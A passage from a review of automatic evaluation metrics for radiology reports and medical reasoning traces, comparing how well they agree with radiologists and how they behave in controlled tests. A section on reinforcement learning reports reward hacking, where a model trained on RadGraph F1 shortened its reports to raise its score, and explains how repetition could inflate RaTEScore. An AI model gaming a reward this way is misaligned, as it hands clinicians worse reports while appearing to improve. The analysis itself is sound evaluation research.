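| CheXbert F1 | −0.126 | −0.339 to 0.093 |

GREEN is well ahead, and its interval barely overlaps with RaTEScore's. Kontogeorgis and colleagues think this is because GREEN ignores insignificant errors, much as CLARITY ignores irrelevant categories. That is plausible, but the study cannot separate this explanation from another: unlike the other metrics, GREEN uses a language model that reads both reports in full.

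RaTEScore contains some information about whether a report is right for the patient. But its interval is almost the same as those of BERTScore and RadGraph F1, so the study gives no reason to prefer it to either. This is disappointing because RaTEScore uses a medical tagger, a medical encoder and weights fitted to radiologists' ratings, while BERTScore has no special treatment of medical terms.

The result shows that CheXbert labels were a poor substitute for the radiologists' judgement, but it does not show that better reports get lower label scores, because the interval includes zero. This matters because researchers have used CheXbert to decide which reports count as acceptable when they tune systems that offer a doctor several drafts. The tuning is meant to guarantee that a chosen share of the sets, such as 70%, contain at least one acceptable draft.

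Kontogeorgis and colleagues tuned one such system with CheXbert and then checked it against the radiologists' judgements. Between 67% and 68% of its sets contained an admissible report, close to the target. But the sets held about five of the ten drafts, and nearly 40% of all drafts were admissible, so a set of that size would often contain an admissible report even if the selection were poor.

The averages also limit what the study shows about GREEN. They test whether a metric scores higher for patients the model handled well, and some patients are easier than others. Suppose all ten reports on a healthy patient are admissible and score 0.9. For a sicker patient, two reports are admissible and score 0.3, and the other eight score 0.425. The averages, 0.9 and 0.4, put the patients in the right order, even though every inadmissible report on the sicker patient scores higher than both admissible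 ones. A doctor choosing between drafts needs to know how reports on the same patient compare, which the averages don't show.

All the reports came from a single model, so the study also can't show whether the metrics would rank two models the way radiologists do. Kontogeorgis and colleagues call for larger studies at several hospitals, with repeated independent ratings.

*CTest-Metric* (2026) found a similar order for CT reports. Expert ratings correlated at 0.70 with GREEN, 0.53 with RadGraph F1, and 0.26 to 0.35 with metrics based on general text similarity. They correlated negatively with CRG, a label-based metric. The sample was unusual because the team chose reports on which the metrics disagreed. Only two reviewers took part.

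### Why the figures differ

The table below compares the main results, with signs changed where needed so that a positive number always means agreement. The CheXbert column mixes versions of the metric because some teams compared its embeddings and others compared its labels.

| Ratings | Coefficient | RaTEScore | GREEN | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | Kendall | 0.527 | – | 0.515 | 0.499 |
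| ReXVal, significant errors | Kendall | 0.39 to 0.57 | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.41 to 0.64 | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| RaTE-Eval passages | Kendall | 0.462 | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.439 | 0.294 |
| RadEval expert set | Kendall | – | 0.183 | 0.011 | −0.074 |
| RadEvalX | Kendall | 0.265 | 0.315 | 0.124 | 0.290 |
| CLARITY | Spearman | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.372 | −0.126 |

The choice of correlation coefficient accounts for some of the spread. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* gives a rule of thumb that a Spearman or Pearson correlation of about 0.7 can correspond to a Kendall correlation of about 0.5. GREEN's 0.700 in CLARITY therefore probably indicates weaker agreement than its 0.62 to 0.70 on ReXVal.

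**Counts and ratings.** The same paper shows how much depends on what the radiologists were asked to produce.

On the RadEval expert set, where radiologists counted errors, the number of errors that GPT-4.1 mini found with GREEN's instructions had a correlation of 0.561 with the radiologists' counts, while the GREEN score from the same output reached only 0.332. On RaTE-Eval, where radiologists rated passages from 0 to 5, the score had the higher correlation, at 0.420 compared with 0.197 for the count. This is because error counts rise with the length of a report, whether a model or a radiologist does the counting, while the GREEN score is a ratio and, like a rating on a fixed scale, mostly does not.

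CRIMSON, which led on ReXVal, scored below GREEN in these tests with all three language models used to run it. It reached 0.20 to 0.26 on the RadEval expert set and 0.22 to 0.30 on RaTE-Eval. The comparison is a little unfair to CRIMSON because its developers used GPT-5.2, which was not one of the three models, and wrote its rules for chest X-rays, while RaTE-Eval covers the whole body.

The 624 candidate reports in the RadEval expert set form 194,376 pairs, but only 624 of those pairs (about 0.3%) consist of two reports on the same study. A pooled correlation therefore mostly compares reports on different patients, whose reference reports differ in length and difficulty.

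*RadEval* reports correlations both pooled across studies and within studies. GREEN's correlation hardly changes, from −0.183 pooled to −0.195 within studies, but BERTScore's goes from −0.027 to −0.160 and BLEU's from +0.034 to −0.153. BERTScore and BLEU therefore give some help in choosing between reports on the same patient, but their scores are not comparable across patients. CLARITY's averages compare only different patients, so they don't help in choosing between reports on the same patient.

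Agreement was lower on the two sets in which models wrote all the candidate reports and radiologists counted errors. Calamida and colleagues saw the same drop with their own metric, which had a high correlation with the ReXVal ratings but not with their radiologists' ratings of M2Tr's reports. One possible reason is that a report on another patient differs from the reference in obvious ways, while a model's mistakes can be subtler.

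The ratings are also noisy. Calamida and colleagues note that radiologists often scored the same report differently, despite efforts to make the scheme objective. Averaging six radiologists' ratings, as in ReXVal, removes more of this noise than a consensus of two, so the same metric can appear to agree better with the larger panel.

Errors in the reference report lower a metric's correlation in CLARITY but not in the other studies, where the raters relied on the same reference as the metric. Even if a metric compared two reports perfectly, its scores would differ from the ratings of CLARITY's radiologists whenever the reference was wrong about something relevant. The CLARITY figures are therefore the better estimate of how well a metric measures a report's accuracy about the patient, while the other studies' figures are the better estimate of how well it compares two reports.

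### What the radiologists judged

Under these rating schemes, radiologists did not judge whether a report's reasoning was coherent. ReXVal's six categories all describe differences from the reference, and the sentence-level part of RaTE-Eval uses the same six. The ratings of longer passages in RaTE-Eval measure the share of correct diagnoses, regardless of the reasoning behind them. In RadPref, radiologists rated overall clinical quality and correctness relative to the reference.

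RadEvalX adds two categories, for uncertainty that the candidate report introduces or leaves out. These come close to assessing reasoning, because a diagnosis can be more confident than the evidence supports. But the radiologists compared the candidate's uncertainty with the reference's, and did not judge whether the findings justified it.

In CLARITY, radiologists give each category of finding one accuracy label. If a report both asserts and denies a pleural effusion, the radiologist has to choose a single label for that category, and the data will not show the contradiction.

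Some raters may have marked incoherent reports down anyway. They had the most opportunity to do so in RadPref, where they gave overall ratings and some reports contained findings added by a language model that could conflict with the rest of the text. Without a separate coherence rating, though, nobody can tell how much this affected the results.

ReXVal and RaTE-Eval could not have tested whether the metrics track coherence, even if they had asked raters about it. Radiologists wrote all the candidate texts, so nearly all were presumably coherent, which would leave too little variation to test a metric against. The first part of RaTE-Eval used single sentences, which rarely contain an argument. Every text in both studies was a report or part of one, not a reasoning trace.

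Of the categories in these schemes, "inarticulate report/grammar" in the RadEval expert set comes closest to judging a text by itself, although it concerns language rather than logic. Within studies, RadCliQ had the strongest correlation with significant errors of this kind (−0.350), followed by two metrics based on text embeddings. GREEN, the best metric for significant errors overall, was not among the top three.

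## Controlled tests with altered reports and with training against a metric

Controlled tests alter a report in a known way, so researchers know in advance which version should score higher. Correlations with radiologists' ratings, in contrast, can't show which feature of a report moved a score, because real reports differ in many ways at once. The ratings also vary between radiologists. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the six ReXVal radiologists' counts of significant errors. The average correlation between two radiologists' counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the type of error and the set of candidates.

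### Synonyms and opposites

Zhao and colleagues ran a controlled test with altered reports when they introduced RaTEScore. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, rewrite 847 texts from MIMIC-IV twice, once with synonyms and once with the opposite meaning. A metric passes if the synonym version scores higher than the opposite version when each is compared with the original. In their example, the original is "The appendix is well visualized and air-filled." The synonym version is "The appendix is seen and contains gas", and the opposite is "The appendix is poorly visualized and not air-filled."

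| Metric | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 67.0% |
| CheXbert similarity | 66.6% |
| RadGraph F1 | 46.3% |
| METEOR | 16.8% |
| BERTScore | 14.0% |
| BLEU | 11.9% |

Random guessing would pass half the time. BERTScore and the word-based metrics do much worse because the opposite version usually keeps more of the original wording. In the appendix example, the opposite version shares six words with the original, while the synonym version shares four. Even METEOR, which counts dictionary synonyms as well as shared words, passes only one time in six. RaTEScore overcame much of this bias, which is evidence that its penalty for mismatched types helps.

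Its lead over CheXbert is negligible, at three or four texts out of 847. This is a little disappointing because CheXbert was trained only on chest X-ray reports, while these texts cover the whole body.

Some of the failures may not reflect flaws in the metrics. "Seen" is weaker than "well visualized", and if Mixtral distorted the meaning of a synonym version, a lower score could be correct. RadGraph F1 may also have failed some cases because of ties, since it gives zero to any text that shares no entity with the original, and a tie at zero does not count as a pass.

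Still, RaTEScore failed on about 280 of the 847 texts, even though the test only required it to rank two versions of the same text. A user looking for contradictions normally has one candidate report and must decide whether its score is suspiciously low. This is harder than ranking because scores vary between reports for many other reasons.

Contradictions inside a reasoning trace would also be difficult to find by scoring its sentences against one another with RaTEScore. Contradictory sentences can score higher than unrelated ones, as in the Foley catheter example, so a low score would mostly indicate a change of subject.

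### RadJudge

Baharoon and colleagues built RadJudge to test clinical judgement on harder cases. It has 30 cases in ten categories, and each case has several candidate reports. Three cardiothoracic radiologists reviewed the candidates independently and had to agree on the right order. A metric passes a case if its scores put the candidates in that order. If the radiologists considered two candidates clinically equivalent, the metric's scores for them must be within 0.01 of each other.

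CRIMSON passed all 30 cases, GREEN passed 10, and RaTEScore passed 8, as did CheXbert and RadCliQ. Each category has three cases:

| Category | RaTEScore | GREEN | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic precision | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Clinical significance | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| False findings | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Clinical practicality | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Measurement errors | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Location errors | 0 | 3 | 3 |
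| Partial credit | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Normal findings | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Patient context | 0 | 0 | 3 |

RaTEScore's zero for paraphrase is surprising, because recognising synonyms was one of its main purposes. The 0.01 tolerance may explain it. "Cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" have similar but not identical embeddings, so swapping them will often move the score by more than 0.01. A metric can fail these cases and still penalise paraphrases much less than BLEU does.

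RaTEScore's zero on location errors is more serious. The metric deducts little for confusing "left lung" with "right lung" because they are entities of the same type with similar names. GREEN, which has a separate category for wrong locations, passed all three of these cases. RaTEScore was very unlikely to pass the cases on patient context because its formula doesn't include the patient's age or the reason for the scan.

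RaTEScore did best on diagnostic precision, passing all three cases, but so did BERTScore, which has no medical component. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that RaTEScore handles diagnoses well.

CRIMSON's perfect result is much weaker evidence than it looks, because its developers built the test. They present sample cases as illustrations of CRIMSON's own design principles, such as ignoring normal findings and adjusting for age, and a metric designed on those principles should pass such cases. The radiologists' agreement suggests that the principles are sensible, but RadJudge can't show how CRIMSON would do on cases chosen by someone else. The cases were also selected to be difficult, so RaTEScore's 27% pass rate doesn't indicate how often it misjudges ordinary reports.

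### Changing only the writing style

Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024), in *ReXamine-Global*, tested whether a metric's score depends on how a radiologist writes. They took 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. The styles varied widely; for example, reports from Taiwan were full of abbreviations, and those from Germany had been machine-translated.

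GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR without changing its content. It then introduced errors into a few lines of the rewritten report to create the candidate. Each metric scored the candidate twice, against the original report and against the restyled one. Since the two references have the same content, a good metric should give the same score both times.

Six of the seven metrics rated the candidates significantly better against the restyled reference at every hospital. For the Taiwanese reports, the average RadGraph F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.69, BERTScore from 0.41 to 0.86 and CheXbert similarity from 0.70 to 0.83. BLEU and two versions of RadCliQ also improved. The exception was FineRadScore, which uses GPT-4 to count the lines in a report that need correcting.

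The size of these shifts probably overstates the effect of style. GPT-4 was instructed to leave most lines of the restyled report unchanged, so the candidate shared whole sentences with that reference as well as its style. Reports by two radiologists at the same hospital would not match so closely. In addition, a clinician checked only ten of the restyled reports for changes in content.

Banerjee and colleagues checked the metrics against the number of errors that an internist and a radiology resident counted in the candidate reports. With the original references, FineRadScore's Spearman correlation with the experts was between 0.34 and 0.60, depending on the hospital. RadGraph F1's ranged from −0.27 to 0.21, so at some hospitals it tended to score worse reports higher.

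Two of the Lebanese reports show how this happens. One candidate called an enlarged heart normal and made four other errors, but kept most of the radiologist's terms and got a RadGraph F1 of 0.62. Another scored 0.35, though the experts found only one error in it. That error was not trivial, since the candidate reported a consolidation that the radiologist had ruled out, but rewording also reduced the number of matches and lowered the score further. For example, the candidate described the heart's outline as within "the acceptable range" where the radiologist had written "normal".

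RaTEScore was not among the seven metrics. Its embeddings should make it less sensitive to wording than RadGraph F1, and ReEvalMed gives some evidence of how much wording still matters.

### Significant errors, harmless changes and contradictions

Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to alter one aspect of a chest X-ray report at a time. The 12 aspects include location, severity, negation, uncertainty, writing style and internal contradiction. Clinicians checked all 400 resulting pairs, half of which contain a clinically significant error and half a harmless change. A useful metric should give low scores to the significant errors and high scores to the harmless changes.

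These are average scores out of 100 for five of the nine metrics, over all pairs and for the contradictions alone:

| Metric | All: significant | All: harmless | Contradictions: significant | Contradictions: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 | 87.7 | 83.6 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 84.6 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 | 78.6 | 73.2 |
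| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 95.2 |

RaTEScore gave higher scores to reports with significant errors than to reports with harmless changes. The gap was widest for negation, which the metric was designed to handle. Significant errors, such as turning "No evidence of pneumothorax" into "Pneumothorax is present", averaged 91.7. Harmless changes, such as turning "No pleural effusion is seen" into "There is no definite pleural effusion", averaged 64.6. Harmless changes of style averaged 72.3, so rewording alone lowers the score substantially.

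Much of the gap comes from how Li and colleagues built the pairs. They kept a lot of unchanged text around the significant errors, so that the error would be the main difference between the two reports. For the harmless changes, they often kept only the altered part, so that surrounding text could not raise the score. Any metric that averages over a report will therefore tend to score the pairs with significant errors higher than those with harmless changes. RaTEScore's 91.7 is close to the 94 that its formula gives when one of ten equally weighted findings is reversed.

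The test therefore shows that RaTEScore is a poor measure of how dangerous an error is when reports differ in length, as they do in practice, but it can't show that RaTEScore would score a dangerous error higher than a harmless change in reports of equal length.

The contradictions are the most direct test of coherence in any of these studies. In the example of a significant contradiction, the reference contains "The lungs are clear" and the altered report adds "There is consolidation in the right base." All nine metrics scored the significant contradictions higher on average than the harmless ones. The harmless example isn't really a contradiction, because its two statements, that there are no "larger" effusions and that minimal ones may exist, are compatible.

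GREEN scored the significant contradictions lower than RaTEScore did (68.1 compared with 87.7), but it gave the harmless ones almost the same score. It seems to have penalised the added sentence whether or not it made the report inconsistent. To separate the two effects, the test would need a third version of each report, with an added finding that is equally serious but compatible with the rest. The test also had only ten pairs of each kind.

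In a smaller test, Li and colleagues altered four reports at five levels of severity, from changes of style to logical contradictions. The fourth level contained several significant errors, typically three. Scores should fall as severity increases, but for all the metrics they rose from the fourth level to the fifth, which contained the logical contradictions. One of the contradictory reports said that a catheter had been removed and later called the same catheter malpositioned.

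This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each contradiction added only one sentence, while the level below changed several parts of the report, so any metric that counts differences would score the contradiction higher. It is also debatable whether the contradiction is worse. One report at the level below included an invented consolidation, moderate effusion and small pneumothorax, which could lead to unnecessary treatment, whereas a puzzling sentence about a catheter might just prompt a phone call. The result still confirms that the metrics give no special weight to inconsistency.

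### Training a model to raise the score

Researchers choose the alterations in these tests, so they can only find weaknesses they thought of. Reinforcement learning is a less predictable test. A model writes reports, a metric scores them, and training makes high-scoring reports more likely. If the metric doesn't measure some quality, the model's reports can lack it without scoring lower.

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each image, the model writes several reports, and each gets an advantage:

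Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Rᵢ is the metric's score for report i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If four reports score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last report more likely and the first less likely. It treats the two middle reports alike, even if one is nonsense. Most versions also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits how far it can exploit a metric.

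In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained the same chest X-ray model, RadVLM, with four different metrics as the reward, including GLEU, which is related to BLEU.

| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |
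| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |

Training on RadGraph F1 cut the reports to less than half their length and made them worse by every other measure. Gundersen and colleagues see strong signs of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. The other three rewards raised RadGraph F1 more than training on it did. This may be partly because the reward was a different version of RadGraph F1 from the one used for evaluation.

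The definition of F1 may explain why the reports shrank. Adding a statement raises F1 only if its chance of matching the reference is more than half the current F1, so at an F1 of 0.2 the chance must be more than one in ten. Common normal findings easily exceed that threshold, but a specific description of an unusual abnormality may not, because RadGraph F1 requires the exact terms. A model that drops such descriptions scores slightly higher but omits what the doctor most needs to know.

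*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) describes another weakness of RadGraph F1 by comparing two candidate reports for a normal chest X-ray. A readable paraphrase of the reference scores 0.50, while a string of repeated words that begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" scores 0.75. BLEU ranks them correctly, giving the paraphrase 0.167 and the string 0.029.

The string shows what the metric would reward, but no model learned to write it. When Guo and colleagues trained a model on RadGraph F1, its BLEU-4 score, which counts matching runs of up to four words, rose slightly from 0.118 to 0.123. That score would have collapsed if the model had started writing such strings. Their training method may have prevented this, since it regularly resets the model to the version that did best on a mixture of metrics. Training on BLEU-4 raised the F1 for diagnostic labels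 from 0.474 to 0.506, while training on RadGraph F1 raised it only to 0.480.

Surprisingly, BLEU was one of the worst metrics in the synonym test but one of the better rewards. This is probably because it compares all the words, so a model can neglect less of the report. A model that copies radiologists' phrasing also tends to reproduce their findings. Labels alone made a poor reward, and Guo and colleagues found that training on them collapsed early every time. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) combines CheXbert labels with BLEU-2, partly to keep the language fluent.

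### RaTEScore as a reward

RaTEScore has served as part of a reward too. Zhang, Malon and colleagues (2025), in *EditGRPO*, trained a general model with 3 billion parameters to write chest X-ray reports, using the sum of three metrics:

R = RadGraph F1 + CheXbert F1 + RaTEScore

They also used RaTEScore's tagger to correct half of the reports in each group during training. If a report contradicts the reference about whether a finding is present, the software replaces the sentence with one from the reference. It replaces or deletes sentences with unsupported findings and adds sentences for missing findings at the end. Their position doesn't affect the score because RaTEScore ignores order.

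On MIMIC-CXR, the trained model's RaTEScore was 0.571, compared with 0.543 for a model that had only learned to imitate radiologists' reports. GREEN, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.358 to 0.383. This is some evidence that the reports really improved, although GREEN compares them with the same references. RadGraph F1 fell slightly, despite being part of the reward.

The results on smaller collections are mixed. On IU-Xray, GREEN rose by 7.1 points and RaTEScore by 2.2. On PadChest-GR, RaTEScore rose by 11.0 points, while the other gains Zhang and colleagues report were at most 3.8. A much larger gain in the rewarded metric than in the others is a typical sign of reward hacking, but one dataset is not enough to establish it. Radiologists did not assess the reports, and Zhang and colleagues say such an assessment is still needed.

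Another experiment, on IU-Xray, left CheXbert out of the reward. With only RaTEScore and RadGraph F1, the F1 averaged over the 14 labels fell from 5.3% to 3.6%. Adding CheXbert raised it to 6.1% and lowered the other metrics only slightly. This average counts rare labels as much as common ones, so the fall suggests that the two entity-based metrics rewarded finding rare abnormalities too little. But the scores were very low to begin with, and the experiment doesn't separate RaTEScore's influence from RadGraph's.

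In a failed run, Zhang and colleagues applied GRPO without first training the model to imitate reports, and it largely stopped reporting abnormalities, often producing a generic statement that there were no findings. Its CheXbert F1 was 0.138, 73% lower than that of the model trained only by imitation, but its RaTEScore was 0.407, only 25% lower. Its GREEN score was also about 25% lower, probably because GREEN, like RaTEScore, gives credit for normal findings.

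A model trained on RaTEScore alone might also learn to raise its score by repeating correct entities. Suppose a candidate contains one correct entity and one invented finding with a similarity of 0.4 to its nearest match. With equal weights, its precision is 0.7. If the candidate states the correct entity four times, precision rises to (4 + 0.4)/5 = 0.88, and recall does not fall. This prediction comes from the formula. Zhang and colleagues did not observe the effect, and the other two metrics in their reward would not necessarily encourage repetition.

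None of these experiments used RaTEScore or the other metrics to train the models' reasoning directly. Zhang and colleagues trained their model without a reasoning trace because they consider the report a record of the reasoning. Gundersen and colleagues trained one version of RadVLM to write a trace first, but the reward depended only on the report that followed, so the trace could have contradicted itself or the report without lowering the reward. This version scored 32.9 on GREEN, compared with 32.7 for the version without a trace.

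## Comparing reasoning steps with an expert's steps

Some researchers now score the reasoning trace itself by comparing it with an expert's steps on the same case. *A roadmap for medical large language models*, a 2026 review, explains that older measures don't adequately show whether a model's output is clinically valid. Exam questions can measure recall of medical knowledge, and reference-based text metrics can measure how similar two texts are.

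An expert's step can be an inference, such as "new consolidation a week after admission suggests a hospital-acquired infection". Depending on what it counts, a measure that compares steps could therefore reveal flaws in an argument that do not show up in RaTEScore's lists of entities.

Newer models have replaced all the models tested in these studies, so the results are better evidence about the measures than about how well current models reason.

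### Counting the expert's steps

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, built MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 medical questions with step-by-step reasoning by experts. They took the questions from ten public datasets, removed questions with images, and kept only those that need several steps of reasoning. Two physicians worked independently on each question, and a third settled any disagreement.

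Their scoring method is called LLM-w-Rationale, where "rationale" means the written-out reasoning. An LLM judge receives the question, the model's whole trace and one expert step at a time. It answers yes or no to whether the trace supports that step. The score is a form of recall:

score = expert steps that the trace supports / all expert steps

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a 62-year-old man who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke. He develops a fever and a cough that brings up pus, and an X-ray shows new consolidation on the right. The question asks which of five microorganisms is the most likely cause. The expert reasoning has three steps:

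1. The fever, a white cell count of 8,900 and a neutrophil share of 72% suggest a bacterial infection.
2. A new fever, cough and consolidation a week after admission suggest hospital-acquired pneumonia.
3. In early-onset cases without a ventilator, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, made the first two points. It then wrote that *Streptococcus pneumoniae* can cause hospital-acquired pneumonia and chose that as its answer. It scored 2/3 for reasoning, although its answer was wrong.

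The partial credit is reasonable, but the score does not show the flaw in the argument, which is that the model went from "can cause" to "most likely" without giving a reason. LLM-w-Rationale records only that the third expert step is missing, so a model that stopped after the second step and guessed would also score 2/3.

The expert steps also have problems. Llama's trace describes the white cell count as "slightly elevated", but 8,900 is normal for an adult. The trace still gets credit because the expert step also treats the count as a sign of infection. The third expert step is about early-onset pneumonia, which usually means pneumonia that starts within the first four days in hospital, but this patient fell ill after a week. A model that reasoned more carefully on either point could score lower.

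LLM-w-Rationale can detect a missing link if the experts listed it as a step. It does not penalize an invalid link, because it never scores the model's additional statements. A trace that contained all three expert steps and then concluded "therefore *Streptococcus*" would score 3/3.

A contradiction can even raise the score. If a trace names one bacterium as the most common cause and elsewhere names another, one of those statements may match the expert's. The judge reads the whole trace and could detect the conflict, but it doesn't always. In one case, Zhou and colleagues found that the judge had credited a tentative line of reasoning that the model, Qwen3-32B, later rejected.

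### Good coverage with wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues tested eight general models on the benchmark: GPT-4o, OpenAI o3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. They also tested four medical models: MedGemma-27B, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, Med42-70B and Baichuan-M1-14B.

MedGemma had the best reasoning according to the experts, who found 75.9% of the necessary steps in its traces. Yet it answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI o3 had the highest accuracy, at 69.2%, but a lower reasoning score than MedGemma.

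MedGemma's result has several possible explanations. The model may often have missed the decisive steps, as in the pneumonia case, or drawn the wrong conclusion from the right steps. Zhou and colleagues also extracted the answers with fixed text patterns, which may have missed some correct ones. The reasoning score can't distinguish these explanations. A clinician would want to know which applies, because a model that regularly draws the wrong conclusion from good evidence needs a different remedy from one that lacks a fact.

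The o3 result may partly reflect how much text each model shows. OpenAI does not reveal o3's full reasoning, so the experts probably scored a condensed explanation, and a shorter text is likely to cover fewer of the expected steps.

Scoring reasoning steps has an advantage over scoring answers when a model has already seen the questions. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the benchmark's questions were in MedGemma's training data. On 200 questions that showed no sign of having been in that data, MedGemma's accuracy fell notably but its reasoning score hardly changed.

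### The judge with and without expert steps

The team compared three kinds of automatic score with experts' scores of the same traces. The first, LLM-w-Rationale, used GPT-4o-mini as a judge and gave it the expert steps. The second used the same judge without those steps. The third measured text similarity with BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BLEURT and BERTScore.

| Method | Pearson correlation with experts' scores | Kendall correlation with experts' ranking of the models |
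|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |
| Judge without expert steps | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| LLM-w-Rationale | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |

Twelve models form 66 pairs. If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.88 means that LLM-w-Rationale and the experts put 62 of those pairs in the same order. The judge without expert steps put about 35 pairs in the same order as the experts, which is little better than chance.

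RaTEScore was not among the metrics tested. BERTScore, like RaTEScore, compares embeddings, so its poor result suggests that RaTEScore could also do poorly, but BERTScore lacks RaTEScore's medical tagger and negation penalty. The questions also cover subjects that RaTEScore's entity types were not designed for, such as pharmacology and medical ethics.

Without the expert steps, the judge had to estimate how many steps a question needed and then count how many the trace supported. It gave all twelve models average scores between 0.823 and 0.907, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.453 to 0.759. This is probably because the judge already had the trace when it made its estimate. It could easily overlook omissions in a trace that reads smoothly, and it would not count those steps as missing.

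This is strong evidence that GPT-4o-mini needed the expert steps, but weaker evidence about LLM judges in general, because all the reported correlations for judging without a reference come from this one small model. A stronger judge might know enough medicine to notice the gaps.

The choice of judge also affects scores when the expert steps are available. Seven larger judges gave Llama-3.3-70B's traces similar average scores, from 0.522 to 0.553. Three small Llama models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave the same traces 0.704 to 0.891, apparently because they answered yes too readily. Rewording the judge's instructions had much less effect, with scores ranging from 0.538 to 0.567.

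With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the experts agreed with about 85% of the steps it credited, and it credited about 84% of the steps they did. It took 52 minutes and cost about 80 cents, while the experts needed almost 62 hours. These savings justify the errors when comparing models on hundreds of questions, but an error in roughly one of every seven credited steps is harder to accept when deciding whether a single trace is sound.

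The paper describes the experts in one place as deciding for themselves how many steps a question needed, and in another as checking whether each step on the prepared list was present. If they used the list, they were doing the same matching task as the judge, and some of the high correlation between them comes from sharing the list.

In either case, the experts measured coverage and did not separately rate whether each step followed from the one before. A correlation of 0.87 therefore shows that a judge can count expected steps much as experts do, but not that it can assess coherence.

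### Checking the model's own steps

MedR-Bench scores both the model's own reasoning steps and how much of the reference reasoning they cover. In *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built it from 1,453 published patient cases, 957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment. They used GPT-4o to reorganise each case report into a standard form and summarise the reference reasoning from the report's discussion section.

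The team includes Weike Zhao and Chaoyi Wu, who are listed first and second on the *RaTEScore* paper. To evaluate the traces, the team built a separate system based on GPT-4o, called the Reasoning Evaluator, instead of using RaTEScore.

The Reasoning Evaluator first sorts a model's steps into four groups. A "citation" only restates the case, a "repetition" restates an earlier conclusion, and a "redundancy" is irrelevant to the decision. The remaining steps count as reasoning. For each of these, GPT-4o chooses search terms, summarises the top three web pages and decides whether the step agrees with them. Finally, it checks which reference steps appear in the trace. The three scores are:

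efficiency = reasoning steps / all steps

factuality = reasoning steps that pass the web check / reasoning steps

completeness = reference steps found in the trace / all reference steps

For example, suppose a trace has ten steps, of which eight are reasoning and six of those eight pass the web check. Suppose it also covers three of the four reference steps. Its efficiency is then 0.8 (8/10), its factuality is 0.75 (6/8), and its completeness is 0.75 (3/4).

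Qiu and colleagues tested OpenAI o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Baichuan-M1. Given all the test results, DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 89.8% of the cases correctly. Gemini scored highest on factuality (98.2%) and completeness (83.3%). QwQ's long traces scored only 71.2% on efficiency and 84.0% on factuality, but their 80.0% on completeness was the highest among the open models. A completeness score alone would not have shown how much of QwQ's reasoning was repetitive or wrong.

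Completeness can detect a missing link if the case report explains it. Efficiency may detect some irrelevant premises. In the earlier example where a model infers pneumonia from a normal heart and the absence of fluid, GPT-4o might classify both findings as redundant.

The factuality check is more likely to miss an invalid link between steps, because in the published formula it uses only a single step and the search results, not the earlier steps. It could reject the step "There is no effusion, so this is pneumonia", but if the same inference is split into two steps, each may pass.

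The web check also can't establish facts about a particular patient, such as whether they have an effusion. One step that reports an effusion and another that denies it might therefore both pass as medically plausible. "Factuality" here mostly means agreement with general medical knowledge, which is only part of clinical factuality.

Four people checked 100 samples of each kind of decision and found that the system was right 98% of the time on effectiveness, 99% on factuality and 90% on completeness. The factuality figure is less impressive than it looks because most models' steps were over 90% factual, so a checker that approved every step would also be right most of the time. The sample may have contained few false steps, which a checker most needs to catch.

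### Atomic facts

A related method splits both the trace and the reference into atomic facts, the smallest statements that someone could verify separately. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) used it on ClinMM-Bench, a set of 1,089 difficult published cases. Models receive the patient's history, test results and images over about five turns per case and have to update their diagnosis.

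The method has three scores. Fact recall is the share of reference facts that appear in the model's output. Hallucination is the share of the model's facts that the reference does not support, and fact density is the share of the model's facts that are "valid".

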